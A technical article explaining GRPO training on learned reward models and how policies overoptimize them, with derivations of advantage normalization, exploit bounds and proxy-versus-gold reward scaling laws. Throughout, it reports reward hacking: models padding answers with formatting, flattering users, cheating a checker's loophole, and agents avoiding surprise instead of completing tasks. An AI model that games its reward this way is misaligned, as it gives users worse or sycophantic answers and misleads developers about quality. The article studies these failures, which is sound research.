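# Reward overoptimization when GRPO is trained on a learned reward model

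## Group-based training on a reward model, and how it overoptimizes

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring function grades each one, and the algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative that needs less compute than the standard method at the time.

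For mathematics or code, the scoring function can be a program that checks the answer. No such program exists for most chatbot requests, so developers instead use a reward model, a network trained on human or AI preferences that gives a prompt and answer a single score. The score is only an estimate of quality. If training optimizes the score hard enough, it keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

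### Where the scores come from

A reward model starts from comparisons. An annotator, either a person or another AI model, sees one prompt with two answers and marks the better one. To turn these marks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

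Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$. Developers add a small layer to an existing language model so that it outputs one number at the end of the text. They then adjust the weights to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one.

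The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert notes. Because the two answers in a comparison share a prompt, adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine how scores on different prompts relate. For example, a poem with a score of 4 is not necessarily a better answer than a piece of tax advice with a score of 1.

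The comparisons do determine the gap in score between two answers to the same prompt. If the gap is 1, the annotator should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. If it is 0.1, that falls to about 52.5%, close to a coin flip.

### From PPO to GRPO

Before GRPO, the usual algorithm for training a language model on a reward model was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains two networks: the policy, which is the language model itself, and a critic, typically of similar size, which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. PPO limits these updates by clipping. It tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated the answer, and it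 stops pushing once that ratio has moved more than a small margin $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the desired direction. PPO also applies a KL penalty, subtracting $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each token, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the one training starts from. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log-ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. *DeepSeekMath* says the penalty is meant to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model.

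The critic takes up memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because the reward model usually scores only the finished answer while the critic has to be accurate at every token. GRPO drops it and lets the other answers to the same prompt supply the baseline:

1. The policy writes $K$ answers to one prompt. These form the group, and $K$ is the group size (many papers write $G$).
2. The reward model scores each answer.
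3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score. The result is the group-relative advantage.
4. It divides this by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step known below as spread normalization.
5. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the policy takes a clipped step as in PPO.
6. The KL penalty enters as a separate term of the loss. PPO's version enters through the reward.

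Suppose a user asks how to sleep better, $K$ is 4, and the reward model scores the four answers 5, 2, 2 and 1. The mean is 2.5, so the group-relative advantages are 2.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The standard deviation of the four scores is 1.5, and dividing the advantages by it gives roughly 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

Subtracting the mean suits a Bradley–Terry reward model because it removes the arbitrary offset $c(x)$ shared by all the scores on a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* makes a looser version of this point, that a group-relative advantage matches the comparative data on which reward models are trained. Dividing by the standard deviation isn't justified in the same way, because it rescales the gaps between scores, and the size of those gaps carries information.

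In full, with $K$ for the group size, the policy maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}\right]$$

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

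where $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer, $|o_i|$ its length in tokens, $r_i$ its score and $\rho_{i,t}$ the probability ratio that the clipping limits. In practice the KL term is an estimate from the sampled tokens.

GRPO was first used with learned reward models, although people now associate it with answer checkers. DeepSeekMath trained its reward model from a 7-billion-parameter base model, using labels based on the correctness of answers rather than human preferences. It sampled 64 answers per question and set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the grade-school set GSM8K. Each batch of samples was used for only one update, when the policy being updated was still identical to the sampling policy. The ratio was therefore 1, clipping had no effect, and only the KL penalty restrained the policy.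 Because the old reward model might no longer be good enough to supervise the policy, an iterative variant retrained it on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% of older data, and reset the reference policy to the current one.

The best-known revision of GRPO is Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It removes two divisions from the objective, one by the standard deviation and one by answer length $|o_i|$. The advantage becomes $r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)$. They argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores barely differ, and that dividing by length penalizes a long bad answer less per token than a short one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists two other methods, GPG and AAPO, that also leave out the standard deviation.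 Lambert shows that Dr. GRPO's advantage, multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, equals that of an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, in which the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others.

Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on mathematics questions with no KL penalty, using a rule that returned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect answers in particular much shorter. The algebra behind the two objections applies to any score, but these measurements come from a setting without a reward model and may not carry over to chat training.

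### When the score and the quality part ways

The standard vocabulary comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which training maximizes. The gold reward is the score of a stronger evaluator that stands in for true quality and is not used to train the policy. Overoptimization is the stage of training when proxy reward still rises but gold reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as only the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. A plateau in gold reward is worth including, though, because a developer who watches only the proxy will mistake it for progress.

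Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without the quality that the reward should measure. The 2022 paper treats overoptimization as a special case of reward hacking, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. It helps to distinguish them, because overoptimization shows up when the proxy and gold reward curves are compared, while reward hacking shows up in the text of the answers. A policy can learn a hack while its gold reward is still rising, if it is improving faster in other respects.

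In the example of the user who cannot sleep, suppose the answer that scored 5 gives the same advice as the two that scored 2, but adds headings, a bulleted list and a warm closing paragraph. The annotators whose choices trained the reward model tended to pick answers that looked thorough, and those answers usually were better. This answer is no better than the two that scored 2, but GRPO still assigns the advantage of 1.67 to every token in it, including the headings and padding. The next group of answers will therefore contain more headings. Over thousands of prompts, the average proxy reward rises and the answers get longer, but the advice doesn't improve.

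Flattery can arise in the same way. Lambert recalls that after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Preference data that favor a supportive tone over accuracy can reinforce such answers. Lambert does not link the update to GRPO, and the problem is not specific to GRPO, because any strong optimizer will push a model toward whatever a preference score rates too highly.

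Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy gets high scores from the reward model even on new prompts. Detecting overoptimization therefore requires a different evaluator, because scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model does not reveal it.

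*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the usual explanation for why the two rewards agree at first and then diverge. Early in training, answers with a high proxy reward tend to be good. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data. On such text, the score is an extrapolation and can depend mostly on superficial correlates of quality, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user.

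### Why an answer checker is different

This explanation depends on the reward model being accurate only for some answers, which is its main difference from a checker. Liu and colleagues describe the textbook setting as one where the preference data come from the reference policy's own answers, so the reward model is reliable near that policy and the KL penalty helps keep training there. A rule that compares a final answer with the known solution stays equally valid however long training runs. They therefore drop the KL penalty, which also avoids having to run the reference policy.

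A second difference, especially important for a group-based method, is how often scores tie. A checker returns 1 or 0, so the answers in a group are often all right or all wrong. Every group-relative advantage is then zero, and the prompt doesn't push the policy in either direction. A reward model returns a real number, so exact ties almost never happen. Without a tie, some answers get positive advantages and others get negative ones, even when the four answers are equally good and the gaps between their scores are noise.

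Checkers also have loopholes. Wang and colleagues point out that a rule that checks only the final answer also rewards a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning. Such a loophole exists from the start and stays the same size, whereas a reward model's error can grow as the policy changes, and training shifts the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

### Current practice

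Much recent work with GRPO relies on checkers, but DeepSeek still uses reward models as well. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the December technical report on the company's open model of that name, gives GRPO as the training algorithm and describes a set of reward models that score every answer in a group. Reasoning and agent tasks use rule-based rewards, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. General tasks use a generative reward model, a language model that judges the answer in text, with a separate rubric for each prompt. The tasks are trained together in a single stage of reinforcement learning that runs for thousands of steps, so there is ample optimization pressure.

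The advantage in that report is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)$$

The formula no longer divides by the standard deviation, as it did in 2024, and the description of the objective gives no reason for this. It still divides by answer length, so it makes only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes. The KL penalty also remains, but its strength depends on the domain. For mathematics, the developers found that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results.

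Within two years of inventing GRPO, DeepSeek had removed one part of it, kept another that critics object to, and made a third adjustable. Each choice affects how strongly a flawed reward score influences the policy, or how far the policy can move in response, and so can speed up or slow down exploitation of the reward model.

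## What dividing by the group's spread does to the pull of a flawed reward

When the reward is flawed, dividing by the group's standard deviation, a step that DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped, limits how strongly training can reinforce a greatly overrated answer. But it also magnifies score gaps that are too small to mean anything.

### What the division removes

Take the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ on one prompt and replace each $r_i$ by $a r_i + b$, with $a > 0$. The mean $\bar r$ becomes $a\bar r + b$. The standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, because adding a constant doesn't change how far apart the scores lie. The normalized advantage is then

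$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

which is what it was before. The constants $a$ and $b$ can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward model could use a different unit of measurement on every prompt and the advantages would stay the same. In practice, implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The cancellation is then only approximate, but this makes a difference only when the spread is about as small as that constant.

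Losing the arbitrary offset $b$ does no harm, but losing $a$ discards the size of the gaps between scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group scored 0, 0.5 and 1 with one scored 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The first group contains real differences in quality and the second hardly any, but after the division their advantages are the same.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that rescaling the rewards leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, and they analyse groups of two and very large groups. With two answers, the advantages are +1 and −1 however far apart the scores are, so the policy learns only which answer scored higher. With very large groups, the divisor approaches the true standard deviation of the policy's scores on that prompt. A larger group gives a more accurate estimate of the scale, but the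 division still removes it.

The division also gives the same total push to every prompt whose answers differ at all in score. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that the squared normalized advantages in such a group average exactly 1, while those in a group where all the scores tie average 0. The scores only determine how the answers share that total.

### The limit on a very large exploit score

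Because the total is fixed, no single answer can receive more than a certain share of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove this limit using the sample standard deviation, which divides the summed squares by $K-1$ instead of the $K$ used in the earlier sleep example. The calculations below also use $K-1$ unless otherwise noted, which makes each advantage about 6% smaller when $K$ is 8.

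Write $e_i = r_i - \bar r$ for an answer's distance from the mean. These distances sum to zero, so $e_i$ equals minus the sum of the other $K-1$ distances. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that sum is at most $K-1$ times the sum of their squares. All the squares together add up to $(K-1)s^2$, which gives

$$e_i^2 \le (K-1)\big[(K-1)s^2 - e_i^2\big] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{|e_i|}{s} \le \frac{K-1}{\sqrt K}$$

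Dividing by the group's spread limits the advantage of any one answer to 1.5 in a group of 4, 2.47 in a group of 8, 3.75 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64, the size used in DeepSeekMath. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the group size, so larger groups give weaker protection. Without the division there is no such limit, and an answer the reward model overrates by 1,000 points has a hundred times the pull of one it overrates by 10.

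*Audit Where Hacks Pay* also shows that if one score in a group of $K$ answers falls without limit while the others stay in a fixed range, that answer's advantage tends to $-(K-1)/\sqrt K$ and every other answer's advantage tends to $+1/\sqrt K$. The signs flip for an exploit whose score rises without limit. Its advantage approaches the maximum, and the advantages of all the other answers approach $-1/\sqrt K$, about −0.35 in a group of 8, even if some of those answers are much better than others.

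The division that limits an exploit's advantage also shrinks the differences among the other answers. Suppose one answer out of eight is better and scores 2, while the other seven score 1. The better answer gets an advantage of 2.47, the maximum for a group of eight. Now replace one of the seven with an exploit that scores 9. The exploit gets 2.46, the six weak answers get −0.40 each, and the better answer gets −0.04. The better answer's advantage turns negative because the exploit raises the group's mean from 1.125 to 2.125, so Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, would also push that answer down. The division shrinks the gap between the better answer and the weak ones from 2.83 to 0.36, so the policy learns almost nothing from that group except to imitate the exploit.

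The limit applies to penalties as well. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* gives an example from a task whose automatic check has a loophole. In a group of eight answers, four cheat the check and four fail without cheating. A stricter checker catches one of the cheats, and the training code lowers its score to −5.94. Its advantage is then −2.42, close to the limit, but the three uncaught cheats receive +0.59 each. A harsher penalty could hardly lower the caught answer's advantage further, and training still makes the undetected copies of the same trick more likely.

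### The same push from a gap of 0.08

In one group of eight answers, seven score 1.00 and one that exploits the reward model scores 9.00. The mean is 2.00, the exploit's raw advantage is 7.00 and the standard deviation is 2.83. In a second group, seven answers score 1.00 and the exploit scores 1.08. The mean is 1.01, the exploit's raw advantage is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.0283. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both exploits an advantage of 2.47 and every other answer an advantage of −0.35.

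Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 8 means annotators would be expected to choose the higher-scoring answer more than 99.9% of the time, while a gap of 0.08 means they would choose it 52% of the time. Dr. GRPO would reinforce the exploit a hundred times as strongly in the group with the larger gap, whereas standard GRPO would reinforce it equally in both.

This matters much less when the reward comes from an answer checker. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that when scores are 0 or 1 and a group has at most 16 answers, a group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The standard deviation (computed with divisor $K$) also can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies raw advantages by between 2 and about 4. Scores from a learned reward model have no such minimum spread, and in the two groups above the multipliers are 0.35 and 35.

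When a reward model gives nearly equal scores to similar images, dividing by the group's spread magnifies the small differences between them. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, calls this "illusory advantage" and identifies it as a cause of reward hacking. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, illustrate it with CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt. Four images with scores from 0.360 to 0.390, in steps of 0.010, get the same advantages as four with scores from 0.366 to 0.369, in steps of 0.001. The same algebra applies to text, but how often a chat reward model gives such closely spaced scores depends on the model and the prompts.

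The magnified gaps do more damage if they consistently favour the same kind of answer. If a gap of 0.08 is random, it will favour one kind of answer on this prompt and another kind on the next, so over many prompts the effects mostly cancel and the harm is noisier training. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in the gradient estimated for one prompt. When rewards are divided by the group's spread, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores, so halving the variance doubles the bound if the amount of noise stays the same.

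A small reward error that always favors the same feature is more dangerous than a random one, because its effects add up across prompts instead of cancelling. For example, if a reward model adds 0.08 to any answer with a bulleted list, the bias hardly matters when the answers in a group differ much in quality. But when the answers are otherwise equally good, the bias alone determines their ranking, and dividing by the group's spread makes its effect on training as large as that of a real difference in quality.

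### What happens as the exploit spreads

As training makes the exploit more common, a typical group contains more copies of it. When $k$ of the $K$ answers share the exploit's score and the rest share a lower one, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* gives the advantage of each copy as

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

The gap between the two scores doesn't appear in the formula. For groups of eight, the values are:

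| Answers with the exploit | Normalized: each exploit | Normalized: each other answer | Raw: each exploit, gap of 8.00 | Raw: each exploit, gap of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 7.00 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 6.00 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 4.00 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

As more answers in a group use the exploit, each of them gets a smaller positive advantage, while each remaining honest answer gets a larger negative one. When seven of the eight answers use the exploit, the single honest answer receives −2.47, the lowest advantage possible in a group of that size. This value is the same whether the exploit adds 8 points to the reward or 0.08.

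*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) combines these numbers into one update for the whole group, for scores that take only two values. The update points away from the average lower-scoring answer and toward the average higher-scoring one. If $k$ of the $K$ answers get the higher score and the standard deviation is computed by dividing by $K$, the update's strength is $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$. In a group of eight, that is 0.33 with one exploit, 0.43 with two, 0.50 with four and 0.33 again with seven. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the strength is the square of this number times the gap between the two scores. For a single exploit, a gap of 8 gives 0.88, more than twice the normalized value, and a gap of 0.08 gives 0.009, nearly forty times smaller than it.

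The squaring also means that the division favours exploits that are still rare. In a group of eight with one exploit, the push towards the exploit is 66% of its peak strength with the division and 44% without it. This advantage is modest in small groups, because most of them contain no copy of a rare exploit. If 5% of the policy's answers contain the exploit, about two-thirds of groups of eight have none. With the division, Bay and Yearick's formula puts the average push across all groups at about 25% of what it would be if half the policy's answers contained the exploit. Without the division, the figure is 19%.

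In this two-score example, the push toward the exploit stops once all eight answers contain it, because their scores tie. With a learned reward model, the push usually continues, because exact ties are rare and dividing by the group's spread scales any remaining differences up to full size. The proxy reward may look flat because there is little left to gain, even though the policy's updates are still as strong as at the start. Without the division, the updates would shrink as the score differences shrank.

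Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed a severe version of this in language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. Completing the task earned 10 points and failing earned 0. The agents also earned a small bonus whenever they became better at predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the task reward tied, and the small bonus largely determined the spread. If the bonus is $\lambda s_i$, the division gives

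$$\frac{\lambda (s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the $s_i$. The coefficient $\lambda$ has disappeared. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three cases, with no trend, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Prediction accuracy approached 100%, because the agents had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

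A rule, not a reward model, scored these predictions. Wang's code also computed the spread over as many as 200 individual steps, which is why advantages could reach 9 with only four attempts per task. But dividing by the spread cancels the weight on a learned score in the same way. If a developer adds a doubtful reward model to a trustworthy reward with a weight of 0.01, the low weight does almost nothing to limit the damage on prompts where the trustworthy reward gives every attempt the same score.

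### One scale per prompt or one for the whole batch

PPO implementations usually normalize advantages too, so it would be unfair to compare GRPO with a version of PPO that uses raw advantages. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe the standard practice of subtracting the mean advantage and dividing by the standard deviation over a minibatch, which mixes answers to many prompts. PPO with this step is therefore also unaffected if a reward model doubles all the advantages. GRPO differs in using a separate scale for each prompt.

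If we instead put the two groups of eight into one batch, subtract each group's mean, and divide all sixteen advantages by their common standard deviation, 1.93, the exploit with a gap of 8 gets 3.62 and the one with a gap of 0.08 gets 0.036. These advantages keep the 100-to-1 ratio between the gaps. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues more generally that dividing by a constant shared by the whole batch leaves the best policy for the objective unchanged, whereas dividing by a factor that varies by prompt can change it.

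The example is a hybrid because PPO's baseline comes from a critic, not from the group. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) recommends the same hybrid for GRPO, taking the mean over the group and the standard deviation over the batch. Sun and colleagues also use a batch-level standard deviation, to keep training from becoming sensitive to the units of the reward. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, normalizes over the minibatch because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. However, its comparison on reasoning tasks found no significant difference.

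A shared scale is worse at containing a single absurd score. The limit on one normalized value depends on how many values the code pools, and Wang puts it at 1.5 for 4 values and about 14 for 200. In a large batch, one wildly overrated answer can therefore be reinforced much more strongly than GRPO would allow. It also raises the standard deviation for the whole batch, which weakens the updates on unrelated prompts. GRPO confines both effects to the prompt where the exploit occurred, so it handles rare, enormous errors better than PPO's usual scaling, which is better suited to frequent, tiny ones.

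Scaling each group separately could also correct a reward model that exaggerates every gap on medical questions and understates every gap on poetry. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size for each prompt and notes that many practitioners find it stabilizes training. This defence is strongest when reward differences within a group mostly reflect real differences in quality. Wang found that the defence fails when a minor term in the reward supplies most of the spread.

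### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, they claim that GRPO tolerates an imperfect reward model as long as the model ranks the answers correctly, because relative order matters more than absolute scores and normalization cancels errors the answers share.

Suppose the reward model ranks the $K$ answers in the same order as their true quality, and training shifts probability among them in proportion to their advantages. Then, to a first approximation, the group's average true quality can't fall, because two lists sorted in the same order never have a negative covariance. When $K = 2$, dividing by the group's spread leaves only the sign of the reward gap, so a reward model that ranks the two answers correctly produces exactly the same advantages as a perfect one.

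However, the division contributes little to this guarantee. The covariance argument works just as well for Dr. GRPO, and shared errors cancel because the mean is subtracted. In groups of more than two, the sizes of the gaps still matter. For example, four answers with true quality 0, 5, 6 and 7 have a mean of 4.5, so a perfect reward model would reinforce the top three. A reward model that scores them 0, 1, 2 and 9 ranks them correctly but has a mean of 3, so it reinforces only the last and pushes down two good answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that for larger groups the division adds a distortion that varies irregularly with $K$. In one of its settings, with a reward for diverse answers, the division moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model landed within 0.01 of the prediction.

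Even when the reward model makes no errors, dividing by the group's spread can give prompts the wrong relative weight. Suppose a brief answer is better by 8 points on one prompt and worse by 0.08 on another, and the policy can't yet tell the two kinds of prompt apart. With raw advantages, the push toward brevity on the first prompt is a hundred times as strong as the push away from it on the second, so the policy correctly learns to be brief. Normalizing makes the two pushes equal, so they cancel and the policy learns nothing about brevity.

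Li and colleagues' experiments don't test the claim about rankings. The team trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes with four answers per prompt and no KL penalty, using a reward model that rated politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.655 to 0.756, but the same reward model produced those scores, so an overoptimized policy would also score well. Three annotators compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred the trained model in 72% of cases and the original in 10%. This is better evidence and suggests that the run brought real gains, but it doesn't show whether correct rankings were the reason, because the team never measured how well the reward model ranked the trained policy's answers. The reward model's good fit ($R^2$ of 0.85) was on validation data.

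More basically, the argument assumes that the reward model ranks the answers in a group correctly, and overoptimization generally occurs when it doesn't. If the ranking were always correct, pushing toward higher proxy reward would tend to raise gold reward, apart from trades between prompts like the one above. Gold reward can stall if the reward model gives different scores to equally good answers, but for it to fall steadily while proxy reward rises, the reward model generally has to score worse answers above better ones. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread can't correct either ranking error. Li and colleagues concede that a policy could exploit systematic errors in the reward model, and that larger models might find loopholes that smaller ones would miss.

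*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of four answers in which the reward model scored a bad answer above a good one. The prompt asked for a brief and practical tip. The good answer gave one and scored 8.0, while the bad answer was long, full of bold text and repeated buzzwords, and scored 20.0. The group's mean was 9.0, so the good answer got an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. Dividing by the group's spread reduced the bad answer's advantage from 11 to 1.66, although the paper blames standardization for amplifying the unreliable score. The harm came from the wrong score, which also raised the mean above the good answer's score. Without the division, the bad answer would still have had the higher advantage.

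Such errors become more common as the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data, but rankings can get worse even if the errors stay the same size. As the policy improves, its answers to a prompt may become more alike in quality, so the errors determine more of the rankings. Suppose quality and errors are independent and normally distributed. When quality varies twice as much as the errors, the reward model orders a random pair correctly about 85% of the time. When quality varies only a quarter as much as the errors, that drops to about 58%. The spread of the scores falls by roughly half between the two cases, which would weaken Dr. GRPO's updates by about half, but GRPO's updates stay as strong as before because it divides by the spread.

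Li and colleagues also consider this situation, and worry that the advantage could become very large when the spread is tiny. They suggest that a big update might be harmless because all the answers are then about equally good, and add that tiny spreads were rare in their runs. But the advantage can't become very large, since with four answers it never exceeds 1.5 (or 1.73 if the standard deviation divides by $K$, as theirs does). The update is harmless on average only if the remaining reward gaps are random. If they consistently favour longer or more flattering answers, the policy will move in that direction and may eventually reach answers that are no longer equally good.

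## How proxy and gold reward diverge as training goes on

To find out when a policy's answers start getting worse, researchers need to measure true quality at many points during training. Using human annotators each time is expensive, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives this as the reason the effect had often been seen but never carefully measured. In that paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost by replacing the annotators with a reward model.

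### A reward model in place of the annotators

The design has five steps:

1. The researchers pick a strong reward model, usually a large one, and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold model.
2. The starting policy writes pairs of answers, and the gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these marks.
4. The policy trains on the proxy's scores alone.
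5. At regular intervals, the gold model scores a fresh sample of the policy's answers.

The gold model can grade every checkpoint cheaply. The design also defines ranking errors clearly, because the proxy is wrong about a pair whenever the two models rank it differently. With human annotators in place of the gold model, some of the disagreement would come from annotators contradicting each other.

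### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$ and found that two simple formulas fit the gold reward:

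$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Broadly, $a$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. Best-of-n peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and loses its whole gain at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. So if the gold reward of a policy trained with reinforcement learning peaked at a KL of 10, it would fall back to its starting value at a KL of about 74, according to the formula.

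The coefficients change smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy, roughly as a logarithm, so the gold reward can be predicted for proxies of other sizes. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold reward and also to lower it. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers gives a KL of only about 8 by the usual formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The two methods looked similar when gold reward was compared with proxy reward instead. KL therefore measures how far a policy has moved, but not how much of that movement went into raising the proxy reward, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

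The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. The rise and fall in gold reward is therefore not specific to PPO, but neither paper tested training on groups of answers, as GRPO does.

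### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $D$ the KL that the policy may use. In a simplified model where the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

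$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. The proof of the limit from $D$ starts with a policy that chooses without knowing the rewards. A standard inequality shows that a policy within a KL divergence of $D$ from this one can gain at most $D/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. The minimum of this expression is $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, at $t = \sqrt{2D}/\sigma$.

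The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. The policy can therefore at best pick the best of about $2pM$ random draws, and the expected value of that draw is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

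The useful amount of KL therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$, and the gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

The paper tested the rule over this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, it recorded the highest gold reward reached on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80% or less, and a straight line in $M$ explained much less. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fit about equally well, so the data support a logarithm more firmly than its square root. The shape also held in a test with noisy labels, where about a third of the 300,000 labels differed from the gold model's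 own ranking.

However, no policy was trained in these experiments. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

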